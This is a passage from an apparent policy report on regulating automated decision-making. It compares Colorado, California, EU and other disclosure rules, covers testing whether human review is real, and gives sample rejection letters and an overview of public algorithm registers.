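2. **Measure the time per case.** The inspector looks at the spread as well as the average, and checks for batches of rejections within a few seconds of each other. An open window does not prove that anyone was reading, so very short times are stronger evidence than long ones.
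3. **Reconstruct what the recruiter saw.** The log should show whether the recruiter opened the application, when the score appeared and whether a summary replaced the original. The inspector asks some recruiters to explain what the score means.
4. **Test the authority.** The inspector looks for cases in which a recruiter overruled the software and finds out what happened next. If the change needed a manager's approval, or counted against the recruiter's targets, the authority exists mainly on paper.
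5. **Count the departures.** The inspector compares the outcomes with those the software would have produced alone.
6. **Plant errors.** The inspector adds applications to which the software has deliberately given a wrong rank, and counts how many the recruiters correct.

The first four steps can expose a sham like Cigna's with fairly little effort, but they cannot show whether a review that looks careful works. A recruiter may open every application, spend three minutes on it and still follow the ranking every time. The fifth step seems to show whether the review works, but it can do so only together with the sixth.

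### Why the departure rate misleads

If the recruiters followed the ranking exactly, they would invite the top 600. If they instead rejected 60 of those and invited 60 people from further down, the outcome would depart from the ranking in 120 of 3,000 files, or 4%. The employer may present this as proof of independent judgment, while a sceptic may conclude that the recruiters merely approved the ranking. The 4% figure can't show who is right, because two very different situations can produce it.

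| | Model wrong in 4% of files | Model wrong in 20% of files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs among 3,000 files | 120 | 600 |
| Share the recruiters correct | All | One in five |
| Departures from the ranking | 120 (4%) | 120 (4%) |
| Errors left uncorrected | 0 | 480 |
| Expected corrections among 50 planted errors | About 50 | About 10 |

If recruiters never overturn a correct output, the rate at which they depart from the model's outputs equals the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they correct. The departure rate alone therefore doesn't show both how often the model is wrong and how many of its errors recruiters correct. A high rate is no more reassuring than a low one, and the ICO's draft guidance says that frequent reversals after people challenge decisions may point to a faulty system.

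Because the inspector knows how many errors were planted, she can directly measure the share that recruiters correct. If they correct all 50, the first situation is much more likely. If they correct about 10, their correction rate is about 20%. The inspector can then divide the 4% departure rate by this correction rate to estimate that the model is wrong in about 20% of files.

Fifty errors are more than enough to tell these two situations apart. If the true correction rate is one in five, chance variation would usually give between 4 and 16 corrections, far fewer than 50. The estimate of the model's error rate is much rougher, because 4 corrections would imply that the model is wrong in half of all files, while 16 would imply about one in eight. Fifty errors are also too few to reliably distinguish recruiters who catch 80% from those who catch 90%.

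Recruiters also make mistakes. If 60 of the 120 departures replaced a correct result with a wrong one, the recruiters corrected only 60 errors, and the calculation above overstates how many errors they corrected. The inspector should therefore have an independent panel judge a sample of the departures without seeing the model's rank or the recruiter's choice.

Airports already test security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. For hiring, the inspector should invent the applications so that no real person loses an interview. Recruiters can be told that tests take place, but not which files are tests. The errors should resemble the ones the model makes, since anyone would notice an unlicensed applicant ranked first. Some errors should give good applicants low ranks, because the ICO found that managers barely look at applicants with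 low scores.

The test covers only the files that recruiters see. If the inspector submitted applications from ten excellent fictitious candidates and the software placed them below the cutoff, even conscientious recruiters would have no chance to correct the error.

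## Setting which decisions are covered and what may be kept secret

Software also chooses which coupon a shopper gets and which van delivers her groceries, but she doesn't need a statement of roles for these decisions. A drafter has to distinguish them from refusals of loans and jobs, and then decide how much a deployer may keep secret.

### A general test or a list of fields

The GDPR uses a general test, covering an automated decision that has legal effects for someone or "similarly significantly affects" them. Its preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Colorado and California instead list the fields they cover.

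A general test can cover decisions that no legislator thought to list. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her uncreditworthy. The Court assumed that the rules on automated decisions applied. Neither American list mentions phone service, so a customer in Denver or Los Angeles would probably have to argue that her contract was a form of credit.

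The general test's weakness is that the deployer applies it first, so a phone company that considers €10 a month insignificant would tell nobody. With a list, both sides can check whether the decision is on it. The table compares the Colorado statute with the regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026).

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Employees and applicants for employment | Also independent contractors |
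| Housing | Lease or purchase of a home in the state | Any home or sleeping place, even a temporary one |
| Education | Enrolment and opportunities | Admission, qualifications, suspension and expulsion |
| Finance | Financial or lending services | Loans, accounts, money transfers, cheque cashing and instalment plans |
| Health care | Listed, with wide exemptions | Listed |
| Insurance | Listed, with wide exemptions | Not listed |
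| Public benefits | Listed | Not listed |
| Advertising | Excluded | Excluded |
| Small businesses | Covered | Exempt below three size limits |

Colorado's list is longer, but exemptions remove much of the extra coverage. Colorado's act treats insurers covered by a separate state law on algorithms as already compliant in their insurance business. It also exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, from most of its provisions. A hospital need only give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, unless the software decides who gets financial assistance or a job. The act may not cover public benefits agencies either, because it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and an agency could argue that this doesn't describe it. A drafter who lists public benefits should also name public agencies in the definition of a deployer.

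California's list covers more kinds of work than Colorado's. If a delivery company's software drops a driver whom the company treats as a contractor, California's list includes that decision. Colorado's probably doesn't, because it requires work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship.

The California Privacy Protection Agency says it cut insurance and other fields from its draft to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", and that it may revisit the definition. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* blames the cut on industry opposition, a letter from the governor and a board member's worry about the burden on businesses. Simplicity is a weak reason for leaving out insurance, because a company can easily tell whether it sells insurance.

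A sensible compromise is to list the fields covered and add a final clause for other decisions with equally serious effects. Deployers would then know in common cases whether the right applies, and someone in CK's position could rely on the final clause.

### Favourable decisions

Colorado requires a description of the software's role only after an adverse decision. In California, anyone subject to a covered decision, favorable or adverse, can ask how the business used the software's output, but the business doesn't have to tell them unless they ask. An earlier draft of California's rules required a notice after an adverse decision. The agency deleted that requirement in May 2025 and did not restore it when Consumer Reports (2025) asked for it the following month.

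Limiting disclosure to refusals assumes that approval benefits the applicant. Pasquale points out that a lender may earn more from a borrower who keeps running up interest and late charges than from most other applicants, even if she eventually defaults. If a lender's software picks out such borrowers, the people it approves have at least as much reason to ask about it as those it refuses.

Unfavourable terms are harder to define than refusals. Colorado counts terms as adverse if they are materially worse than those offered to "similarly situated" consumers and likely to limit the person's access to the service. The woman whose husband got twenty times her Apple Card limit might meet this test, but she knew about his limit only because they were married. Other customers depend on the lender to make the comparison and admit that it treated them worse. A drafter could instead require a statement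 whenever software gives someone worse terms than the deployer's best offer. The deployer can check this automatically. Everyone else could get the statement on request.

### Prices, advertising and moderation

Colorado covers a personalised price only if it is reasonably likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or otherwise fundamentally alter access to one of the listed fields. Suppose a landlord's software offers a tenant a flat for $1,500 a month but would have offered it to someone else for $1,410. She pays $1,080 a year more but still gets the flat, so the landlord can argue that the price did not limit her access. California's definition covers the "provision or denial" of services and, apart from pay, does not mention price. This is a serious omission because the tenant has no reason to suspect that she got an individual price, whereas a refused applicant at least knows that something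 went wrong.

Both states exclude advertising. California's earlier draft covered profiling for behavioural advertising, which targets people based on what they do online. CalChamber (2025) objected that the draft rules exceeded the agency's authority, and the agency dropped the provision. Consumer Reports wanted the agency to restore the right to opt out of such advertising.

Most banner ads don't need a notice, but some advertisements determine who hears about a job. In September 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge against Facebook, contending that one of its tools let employers show ads for roofing, driving and other jobs only to men. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the people affected were often hard to identify as plaintiffs. Their lawyer explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." If the invented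 employer had advertised this way, the women it excluded would not be among its 10,000 applicants, so a notice to applicants could not reach them. A narrower exemption could cover ordinary advertising but require employers, landlords and lenders to publish how they target their ads.

Colorado also excludes content moderation, so a platform that removes a trader's posts does not have to explain the removal to her under the act. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users whether they used automated means in such a decision. Colorado's exclusion of "search" is worded too loosely. An employer whose recruiters search applications for "forklift" could try to claim it, although the word appears between product recommendations and content moderation and so most naturally refers to the searches consumers make online.

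### Small deployers

California's rules apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three size thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan gives these as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, and more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The invented employer could have revenue of $20 million, hold data on 10,000 applicants and 30,000 customers, and owe none of them a notice. Colorado's rules have no size threshold and also cover non-profits.

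A refusal harms the applicant just as much if the employer is small. Exempting small deployers can also leave a widely used system undisclosed. If 500 landlords with 40 flats each use the same screening software, the software helps decide who lives in 20,000 homes, yet each landlord may be too small to have to disclose it.

The best argument for an exemption is that a small landlord can't explain software she bought. Colorado requires the developer to give her the information she needs for her disclosures, though the developer may withhold trade secrets. With that information, she can easily tell an applicant that software scored his application and that she read only the top five. Exempting small businesses makes more sense for expensive duties, such as running a manual process for people who opt out.

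### Decisions about nobody in particular

Colorado's act covers decisions "about a consumer". When a police force uses software to choose which streets to patrol, or a city uses it to split its road budget between districts, the decision isn't about any particular person. Suppose the police send ten more officers to a district of 30,000 people on the software's recommendation, and then stop more residents there. An officer decides on each stop, and the software never assessed any of the people stopped. The city could write to all 30,000 residents, but none of them could correct an error in their own file, because the software used no files on individuals. A public register suits such decisions better than an individual right.

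But deployers should not be able to stretch this category to cover decisions about individuals. In the Arkansas care programme, the hours set for each of the 23 groups were a general rule, but placing Ethel Jacobs in a group was a decision about her. A statute can provide that applying a general rule or forecast to an identifiable person counts as a decision about that person.

### What a trade secret can cover

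A deployer may want to hide that it used software, what part the software played, or how the software works. The case for secrecy is very different for each. EU law defines a trade secret as information that people in the relevant field don't generally know, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect.

The weights in a scoring model can easily meet this definition. The fact that an employer uses software to screen applications probably doesn't, because a competitor gains almost nothing from learning it. If the employer benefits from keeping this secret only because applicants would object to the screening, that is a reason to disclose it.

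Disclosing the software's part in a decision is much more like disclosing that software was used than disclosing the model's weights. If the hypothetical employer discloses that software rejected the 5,000 lowest-scoring applicants and recruiters read the remaining applications, a rival learns a little about how the employer organises hiring but nothing about how to build the model.

California is more generous to businesses. They must always disclose that they use the technology and for what specific purpose, but they may leave trade secrets out of their explanations of how it works and how they used its output, including what any human did. Consumer Reports asked the agency to remove trade-secret protection from both the advance notice and access requests. A model's weights should stay protected, since a competitor could otherwise apply for a loan and then ask how the lender scored it.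 But Consumer Reports is right that businesses shouldn't be able to use trade secrecy to withhold what part the software played in a decision.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

CK's case shows how long a trade-secret claim can delay an answer. After the phone company refused her, the Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency replied that a trade secret excused it from saying more. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR. The agency had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this did not show her how it had arrived at the score. The information also suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

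CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city decided that the agency had already told her enough. She challenged this in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check its account. The Vienna court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

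The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with two more years at the same address.

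The Court also held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a law, because the authority or court must weigh each case separately.

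This is much better than letting a company judge its own claim, but it can be slow. In a case about a phone contract, more than five years passed between the Austrian judgment of 2019 and the Court's ruling. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more work for the authorities and further questions about when and how companies should consult them. A statute could set a deadline for the authority and require the deployer to hand over everything undisputed immediately, starting with the statement of roles. The ruling is also limited to solely automated decisions, so it may not help the 2,400 applicants whom the invented employer's recruiters rejected.

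### Telling people that something is missing

Colorado lets a deployer make the first judgment on its own trade-secret claim, but a deployer that withholds information for this reason must tell the consumer. This is useful because people rarely question an answer they believe is complete. The act does not require the deployer to describe what it left out or explain why. California's rules are stricter. A business that refuses all or part of an access request because of an exception must explain the basis for the refusal, unless the law forbids explaining, and must provide the rest of the information.

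The Colorado rule may also fail when the developer withholds information. A consumer can ask for the software's name and version and the sources of the data, but the deployer has to provide only what the developer supplied. A developer that withholds information must notify the deployer. The act does not clearly require the deployer to pass this notice on to the consumer, since the deployer itself has withheld nothing, but one added sentence could require it.

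### Fraud and security

Fraud control can justify keeping secret the rules for when a person reviews a case, as well as a model's inner workings. If an insurer disclosed that no person reads claims below $5,000, dishonest customers could send in claims for $4,900. The insurer can still disclose that it uses software to look for fraud, and after deciding a claim, it can tell the customer how the claim was handled.

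Colorado's act has two exemptions for fraud control. One excuses a deployer from any disclosure that would compromise legally required programmes against fraud, money laundering or cyberattacks. The other excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", including identity verification, from the decisions that the act covers. The first exemption would have been enough, and because of the second, a woman whose benefits stop when software fails to match her face to her identity card might never learn that a machine was responsible. The act also requires a deployer to tell the person when it withholds a trade secret, but not when it withholds something under the first exemption.

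California's rules cover fraud decisions and exempt only certain information about them. A business may withhold details if disclosing them would weaken its ability to resist fraud, deal with security incidents or keep people physically safe. It must still disclose that it uses the technology and for what purpose.

An active investigation is the strongest reason to conceal even the use of software, because a suspect who is warned could destroy evidence. This justifies delaying the notice until the investigation ends, but not cancelling it. The GDPR has a useful rule for such cases, which requires national laws that restrict the right of access to provide, where relevant, for telling people about the restriction, unless doing so would defeat its purpose.

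| What the deployer wants to hide | Trade secrecy | Fraud control | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it used software | Not a good reason | Justifies a delay during an investigation | Very rarely a good reason |
| What part the software played | Not a good reason | Can justify hiding which cases nobody checks | Rarely a good reason |
| How the software works | Can protect weights and code, if an authority or court agrees | Can protect limits and warning signs | Can protect details that would help an attacker |

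### Gaming the system

Deployers also worry that ordinary applicants will adapt to whatever they learn. The risk depends on which criteria the deployer discloses and how easily applicants can fake meeting them. An applicant without a licence gains nothing from knowing that software checks for one. If applicants know that recruiters search for "forklift", someone who has never driven one can add the word, but so can a qualified driver who wrote "lift truck".

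Models that rely on indirect signs are the easiest to game. Pasquale describes lenders looking for patterns among reliable borrowers, who may be more likely to buy detergent in bulk or spend less time on social media. If borrowers learned this, anyone could buy detergent in bulk, and the purchase would soon stop predicting reliability. The lender therefore has an interest in secrecy, but the borrower has a strong interest in disclosure, because she may well object to being judged by her household purchases. Verified income is harder to fake, so a lender that relies on it has less to lose by disclosing that it does.

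Individual explanations can also reveal how a model works when people combine them. If the invented employer told each of the 5,000 applicants below its cutoff what would have changed the result, they could compare their letters online and work out much of the model. The statement of roles doesn't create this problem. The employer could tell all 5,000 that software rejected them for a low score and that nobody read their applications, and they still wouldn't know how to raise the score. A deployer that wants to withhold even this to prevent gaming should have to show how an applicant could exploit it.

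## Writing the notice that the affected person receives

After settling what a deployer must disclose, a drafter has to decide when people learn it and in what words. Timing affects what they can do about a mistake. For instance, an employer's software may miss an applicant's licence because it is under her maiden name. If she learns of the software check before applying, she can give both names. If she learns of it with the refusal, she can send a copy of the licence. If the employer tells her only when she asks, she first has to suspect that software was the problem.

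### Before the decision, with it or on request

People can change how they apply only if they receive the notice beforehand. A blind applicant who knows she will face an online test can ask for another version, but asking will help her little after she has failed. Californians also learn from the notice about any right to opt out, though job applicants may not have one. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business need not offer an opt-out or a human appeal if it uses the software solely to assess how well applicants could do the job and the software doesn't discriminate unlawfully. Applicants to such a business can prepare or apply elsewhere, but they can't insist that a person make the decision.

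A notice sent with the decision can describe what happened in one person's case while there may still be time to correct a mistake. Colorado's thirty-day limit is too long for this. If an employer rejects someone on 1 March, she may not learn until 31 March that its software couldn't find her licence, and by then the job may be gone. Quebec requires the notice by the time the person learns the outcome, which is better because a deployer that can send a refusal can also record which step produced it.

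Details that few people want can be given on request. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require deployers to give the software's name, version, developer and data sources immediately to anyone who follows a link in the notice. People who ask by email or post would get an answer within ten business days. The department revised the draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. Business groups want looser rules, while EPIC and two other advocacy groups have asked for stronger ones.

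One dispute is whether deployers should have to name each source of data, such as a particular court or data broker. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, calls this infeasible for companies with complex supply chains and would allow categories such as "public records" instead. But an applicant can't correct a court record without knowing which court holds it. Crenshaw's more reasonable fallback is for the deployer to name only the source that supplied it directly. The applicant could then ask that source where it got the data.

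### What each law requires

| Law | Before the decision | With or after the decision | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | When collecting the data: the software's purpose, the data that affect its output, how the business uses the output, any human's role, and the process for people who opt out | No separate duty | How the software processed the person's data, what it produced and how the business used the result |
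| Colorado | That the deployer uses such software, and how to learn more; a public posting is enough | Within 30 days of an adverse decision: the decision, the software's role and the person's rights | The software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | That the person is subject to a high-risk system, though the act sets no moment for this | No separate duty | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
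| EU: GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | When collecting the data: that the deployer makes solely automated decisions, their logic and their likely consequences | No separate duty | The same, including the procedure actually applied, as the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires |
| Australia | In the privacy policy: the kinds of data used, the kinds of decisions programs make alone and the kinds they contribute to | No separate duty | Nothing further under this principle |
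| Quebec | No separate duty | By the time the person learns the outcome: that the decision was exclusively automated | The data used, the reasons and the main factors |
| France (public bodies) | No individual notice | In the decision: that an algorithm contributed, its purpose and the right to ask for more | The "degree and mode" of its contribution, the data and their sources, the parameters and weights applied to the person, and the operations carried out |

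Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires a deployer to tell the affected person about the system, but not what the deployer's staff did. The act's preamble adds that deployers should describe the system's purpose and the type of decision, and should mention the right to an explanation. Mentioning that right matters most, because people can use it under Article 86 only if they know they can ask for an explanation.

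France has the most useful wording. Its "degree and mode" rule, from a 2017 decree, requires the government to explain how far the algorithm determined the result and in what way. Under such a rule, Arkansas would have had to tell Ethel Jacobs, whose home-care hours its software cut, that software alone set her hours (the degree) by using the nurse's answers to place her in one of 23 groups (the mode). The state would also have had to disclose the parameters that put her in that group.

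A percentage would be a poor way to express how much the software contributed to a decision. An employer may consider twelve things, including whether an applicant has a licence, but if the software can't find her licence, that check alone decides the outcome. The weakness of the French rule is that people have to write in to learn the degree of the software's contribution. A drafter could copy the rule's wording, require a one-sentence answer in the decision itself, and provide the weight given to each factor only to those who ask.

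Businesses in California do not have to give notice when human involvement in a decision is real, as the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, confirms. When they do give notice, they must describe what any human does, which seems to bring the notice close to a statement of roles. But the human described is a reviewer who falls short of the test for real involvement, as the National Law Review explains, such as a recruiter who clicks "reject" without opening anything.

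If the hypothetical employer's recruiters pass the test, the employer must still cover the automatic cutoff in its notice, but it could argue that it need not mention the ranking the recruiters saw.

### Naming the people as well as the software

A statement of roles has to cover both the software and the people involved, preferably in the order in which things happened. An employer that used both to assess an application could truthfully tell the applicant "We use automated tools in recruitment" or "a member of our team considered your application", but each sentence mentions only one of them.

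Colorado's statute requires only a description of the software's role. The August draft adds the role of any human reviewers. In one of its examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that the software's score counted as much as the scores from the employees who interviewed her. She then knows that people supplied half of the assessment, and she can question either half.

Another of the draft's examples is much weaker. A software developer is denied a promotion, and the suggested notice mentions an automated system and says "that decision was reviewed by two human reviewers". She can't tell from this whether the reviewers read six years of her evaluations or only the software's recommendation. Cigna could have said the same of its doctors. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asks for records of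 what human reviewers actually considered. The notice should also include what they considered.

The active voice helps because the sender has to name who or what made the decision. An employer can write "your application was unsuccessful" without knowing who or what rejected it, but it has to find out before it can write "software rejected your application" or "a recruiter rejected your application". The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, also lists the active voice as a feature of plain language in a rule on credit notices, along with short sentences and concrete, everyday words.

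The August draft also would not always require employers to tell applicants that software made the decision. In another example, an employer uses software that draws on a consumer reporting agency's report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Federal law already requires a notice to the other 77, and the draft would only require the employer to add an explanation of their rights and instructions for learning more about the software. The 77 would learn that the software existed, but not necessarily that it chose the ten. Colorado's statute is stricter with lenders, whose federal notice counts only if it also meets the state's requirements. The final rules should treat employers the same way.

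### Letters to three rejected applicants

Suppose the employer puts one sentence in all 9,400 refusals: "We use automated tools to help us assess applications." The sentence is accurate but of little use to any recipient. Statements of roles for three of the applicants might read as follows, provided the law gives them the rights mentioned.

The first applicant failed the licence check:

> Software rejected your application because it found no current licence under the name Anna Keller in the state register. No person looked at your application. Our hiring manager set the rule that applicants need a licence. If you hold one, perhaps under another name, you can send us a copy by 14 March and a recruiter will check it.

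She would probably conclude from the vague sentence that stronger candidates had beaten her. She would not learn from it that the refusal depended on a single fact, which she can prove with one document.

The second applicant scored below the cutoff:

> Software gave your application 41 points out of 100, based on your work history, qualifications and answers to our screening questions. It then rejected the 5,000 applications with the lowest scores, including yours. No person read your application. Our head of recruitment decided how many the software would reject. You can ask for your data, correct errors and request a review by a recruiter.

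The word "help" in the vague version is misleading because it implies that a person assessed the application, when nobody may have even opened the covering letter. If the applicant knows that no person read her application, she also knows that a human review would be the first reading rather than a second opinion.

The third applicant reached a recruiter:

> A recruiter rejected your application after opening it. Software had ranked it 2,900th of the 3,000 applications that our recruiters received, and the recruiter saw that rank. You can ask for the data behind the rank, correct errors in it and request a review by another recruiter, who will not see the rank.

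The vague sentence could mislead her in the opposite direction. She may think a machine rejected her and spend her time disputing the software, although the recruiter might have had a good reason of their own. A letter that mentioned only the recruiter would hide the rank, and the rank may be why her application got so little attention.

The third letter uses "opening" rather than "reviewing" because the employer can prove from a log that the recruiter opened the application. If the recruiter did not open it, the letter has to state that. The letter omits how many seconds the application was open because that figure would invite arguments about how fast people read. The figure is more useful to an inspector comparing hundreds of files.

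Crenshaw would make the third letter harder to obtain. The October draft would let people see their final rank or score on request. Crenshaw would show them only the categories of underlying data, partly because a score could help someone reverse-engineer a model. But one applicant's rank would reveal very little about the model, and without it she can't tell whether the software helped or hurt her.

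The employer can generate all 9,400 letters from three templates and a log that records where each application stopped, its score or rank, and whether a recruiter opened the file.

### Whether people read and understand notices

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2014) argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should largely give it up. For it to work, lawmakers must pick the right facts, companies must present them well, and people must notice, read, understand and use them. Even people willing to study one disclosure will meet far more than they have time for. In their view, legislators keep requiring new disclosures because doing so looks cheap and offends hardly anyone.

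Research suggests that most people don't read notices given in advance. Yannis Bakos and colleagues (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that took their first-born child as payment. Australia's new disclosure will appear in privacy policies, the kind of document that most of these students skipped.

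A refusal letter is different, because it concerns something the reader wanted and has just lost. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax authority to write to 35,050 people who had failed to claim a tax credit, worth about $740 on average, despite an earlier notice. About 14% claimed it after receiving the usual dense letter, and about 23% after receiving one with simpler wording and layout. More than three-quarters of the second group still left the money unclaimed, so many people will not benefit from a right that depends on answering letters.

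Better design also improves understanding. James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo (2007), economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, tested mortgage forms on 819 recent borrowers. Participants answered about 61% of questions about the loan correctly with the forms then in use and 80% with a redesigned form. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simplification can make disclosure work, because a complicated product stays complicated. Their objection is fair for mortgages but weaker for a statement of roles, which only has to convey a few facts about who did what.

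The legal scholar Richard Craswell (2013) replies that counting readers is sometimes the wrong test. Some disclosures are meant to help people choose among existing products, while others are meant to make companies change what they offer. The second kind can succeed even if few customers read it. Colorado's August draft could work this way, because a deployer that can't explain how its software influenced a decision would be breaking the rules, so it would have to find out how its own process works before sending the first letter. Someone other than the applicant may also use the notice. In Arkansas, a legal-aid lawyer could have learned about the algorithm from a single clear letter instead of later, at the court hearing.

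None of these experiments used a letter about an automated decision, so regulators should test the wording of a notice before making it compulsory. They could give each of the three letters to a few hundred people and ask whether anyone at the company had read the application and what the applicant could do next. If many people who received the second letter said a recruiter had read the application, the letter would need rewriting.

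### When every letter carries the same sentence

Deployers have good reason to notify people too often, because they can be penalized for omitting a required notice but lose almost nothing by adding an unnecessary one. This has happened in California under Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that can cause cancer or harm reproduction. Because private parties can sue over a missing warning, businesses have posted warnings so widely, including in hotels and car parks, that people can't use them to avoid the chemicals. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to give a warning too, and the state exempted coffee the following year.

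Constant warnings can also make people overlook the important ones. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of its drug-safety alerts. They were often right to, because many alerts didn't matter for the patient concerned, but the habit is dangerous when an alert does matter.

Industry groups expect something similar in Colorado. AFSA (2026), a lenders' association, warned that one proposed definition of a more-than-trivial factor would cover nearly every model output involved in a credit decision, even if other factors determined the result. The department chose the narrower definition that AFSA preferred. But according to Crenshaw, the October draft presumes that software materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision matched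 it. Crenshaw objects that this mistakes correlation for causation, since a recruiter may reach the same conclusion independently. A deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review.

If the invented employer's recruiters reject 60 of the 600 applicants whom the software ranked highest, the presumption would probably cover the other 2,340 people they reject but not those 60. Yet the 60 have a particular reason to want a statement, because the software favoured them and a person overruled it.

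A notice that states what the machine and the person each did largely avoids the argument over causation, because "the recruiter saw that rank" is true whether or not the rank changed the recruiter's mind. Crenshaw's objection is stronger against expensive duties, such as offering a human review, than against a sentence that the employer can fill in from its log.

Whether the letters differ matters more than how many are sent. If all 9,400 rejected applicants receive the same sentence about automated tools, none of them can tell whether a person read their application. "No person read your application" is true for 7,000 of them and false for the other 2,400, so it remains informative even if every employer in the country uses screening software. California similarly now requires most of its chemical warnings to name at least one chemical.

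A drafter can reduce the number of messages by putting the statement in the refusal letter instead of sending it separately. Colorado's August draft could increase the number, because it would require a deployer that has both an applicant's email and postal addresses to use both, so 9,400 refusals could produce 18,800 messages. The law should also prohibit "we may use automated tools" in any notice sent with a decision, because by then the deployer knows whether it did. A regulator can check for boilerplate by comparing letters to people whom the employer rejected at different steps, since identical letters would show that the employer has not described anyone's case.

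## Building a public register of decisions handed to machines

A public register lists the systems an organisation uses, and anyone may read it. If a woman learns from a letter that software cut her home-care hours, she can check the register to see what else the same department has handed to software. Readers can also work out how the systems are divided among areas of work, which they couldn't do by collecting refusal letters. In the US government's inventory, for instance, 54% of the Department of Justice's entries (170) support law enforcement and 45% of those from the Department of Veterans Affairs (166) concern health care, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

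A register also covers decisions that aren't about a particular person, such as where to send police patrols, and decisions about organisations. The Dutch health inspectorate uses a decision tree that "helps prioritise new healthcare providers", according to the country's Algorithm Register. The GDPR gives a small home-care company no right to a notice about this, but its owner can read the register entry. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes two tools in the US inventory that a welfare agency uses to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. A charity that lost a grant might never have thought to ask about these tools.

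A register doesn't show whether a listed system handled a particular person's case. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, therefore recommends in *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* that public bodies link to the register wherever people will deal with one of these systems. Links in refusal letters would also help, since few people will look for a register they have never heard of.

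### The main registers and their legal force

| Register | Entries | Legal force | What an entry states about software and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 136 (August 2026) | Government policy, compulsory for central departments | Should cover both |
| Netherlands: Algorithm Register | 1,450 (5 June 2026) | No statutory duty; ministries have promised to register some systems | Varies |
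| Amsterdam, within the Dutch register | 69 (5 June 2026) | Same as the Dutch register | Varies |
| Canada: federal AI Register | 409 (November 2025) | Government commitment | Mostly the software |
| US: federal AI use-case inventory | 3,611 (2025 inventory) | Statute | The software's output; no question about what staff decide |

The UK standard is a template for describing a tool, with a central website for the completed records. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, even when an official makes the final choice. A minister told Parliament that records must cover the decision-making process and human oversight, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). On paper, this makes the UK record the closest of the five to a statement of roles. But the government, in *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, tells departments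 to "publish, or show how you plan to publish" a record, so a plan may be enough for now. The 136 records come from 73 public bodies, fewer than two each on average, by the count in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*.

Entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register vary widely in how much they explain. One municipality explains that cameras read number plates at the edge of a pedestrian zone and "an algorithm checks whether access is allowed". If it isn't, the system passes on a picture for enforcement. A driver can tell from this summary which step the software carries out. According to another entry, about online applications for civil documents, the system "automatically checks data such as your personal details, address". The summary leaves out what happens when the check fails and whether a clerk then looks at the application. The space for an impact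 assessment reads "Field not filled in".

Canada's register has the same problem in a more serious setting. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in *Bureaucratic Silences*. One of the better entries covers Security Screening Automation, which the border agency uses to flag "pre-determined areas of concern" while officers make the final decision. One of the worst covers Fuzzy Search, which the same agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. According to the entry, it works across "multiple different datasets so they are properly indexed, identified, scored, and ranked", but the entry contains almost nothing on how officers review the results. A traveller can't learn whether a flag automatically leads to a search or whether an officer can ignore it.

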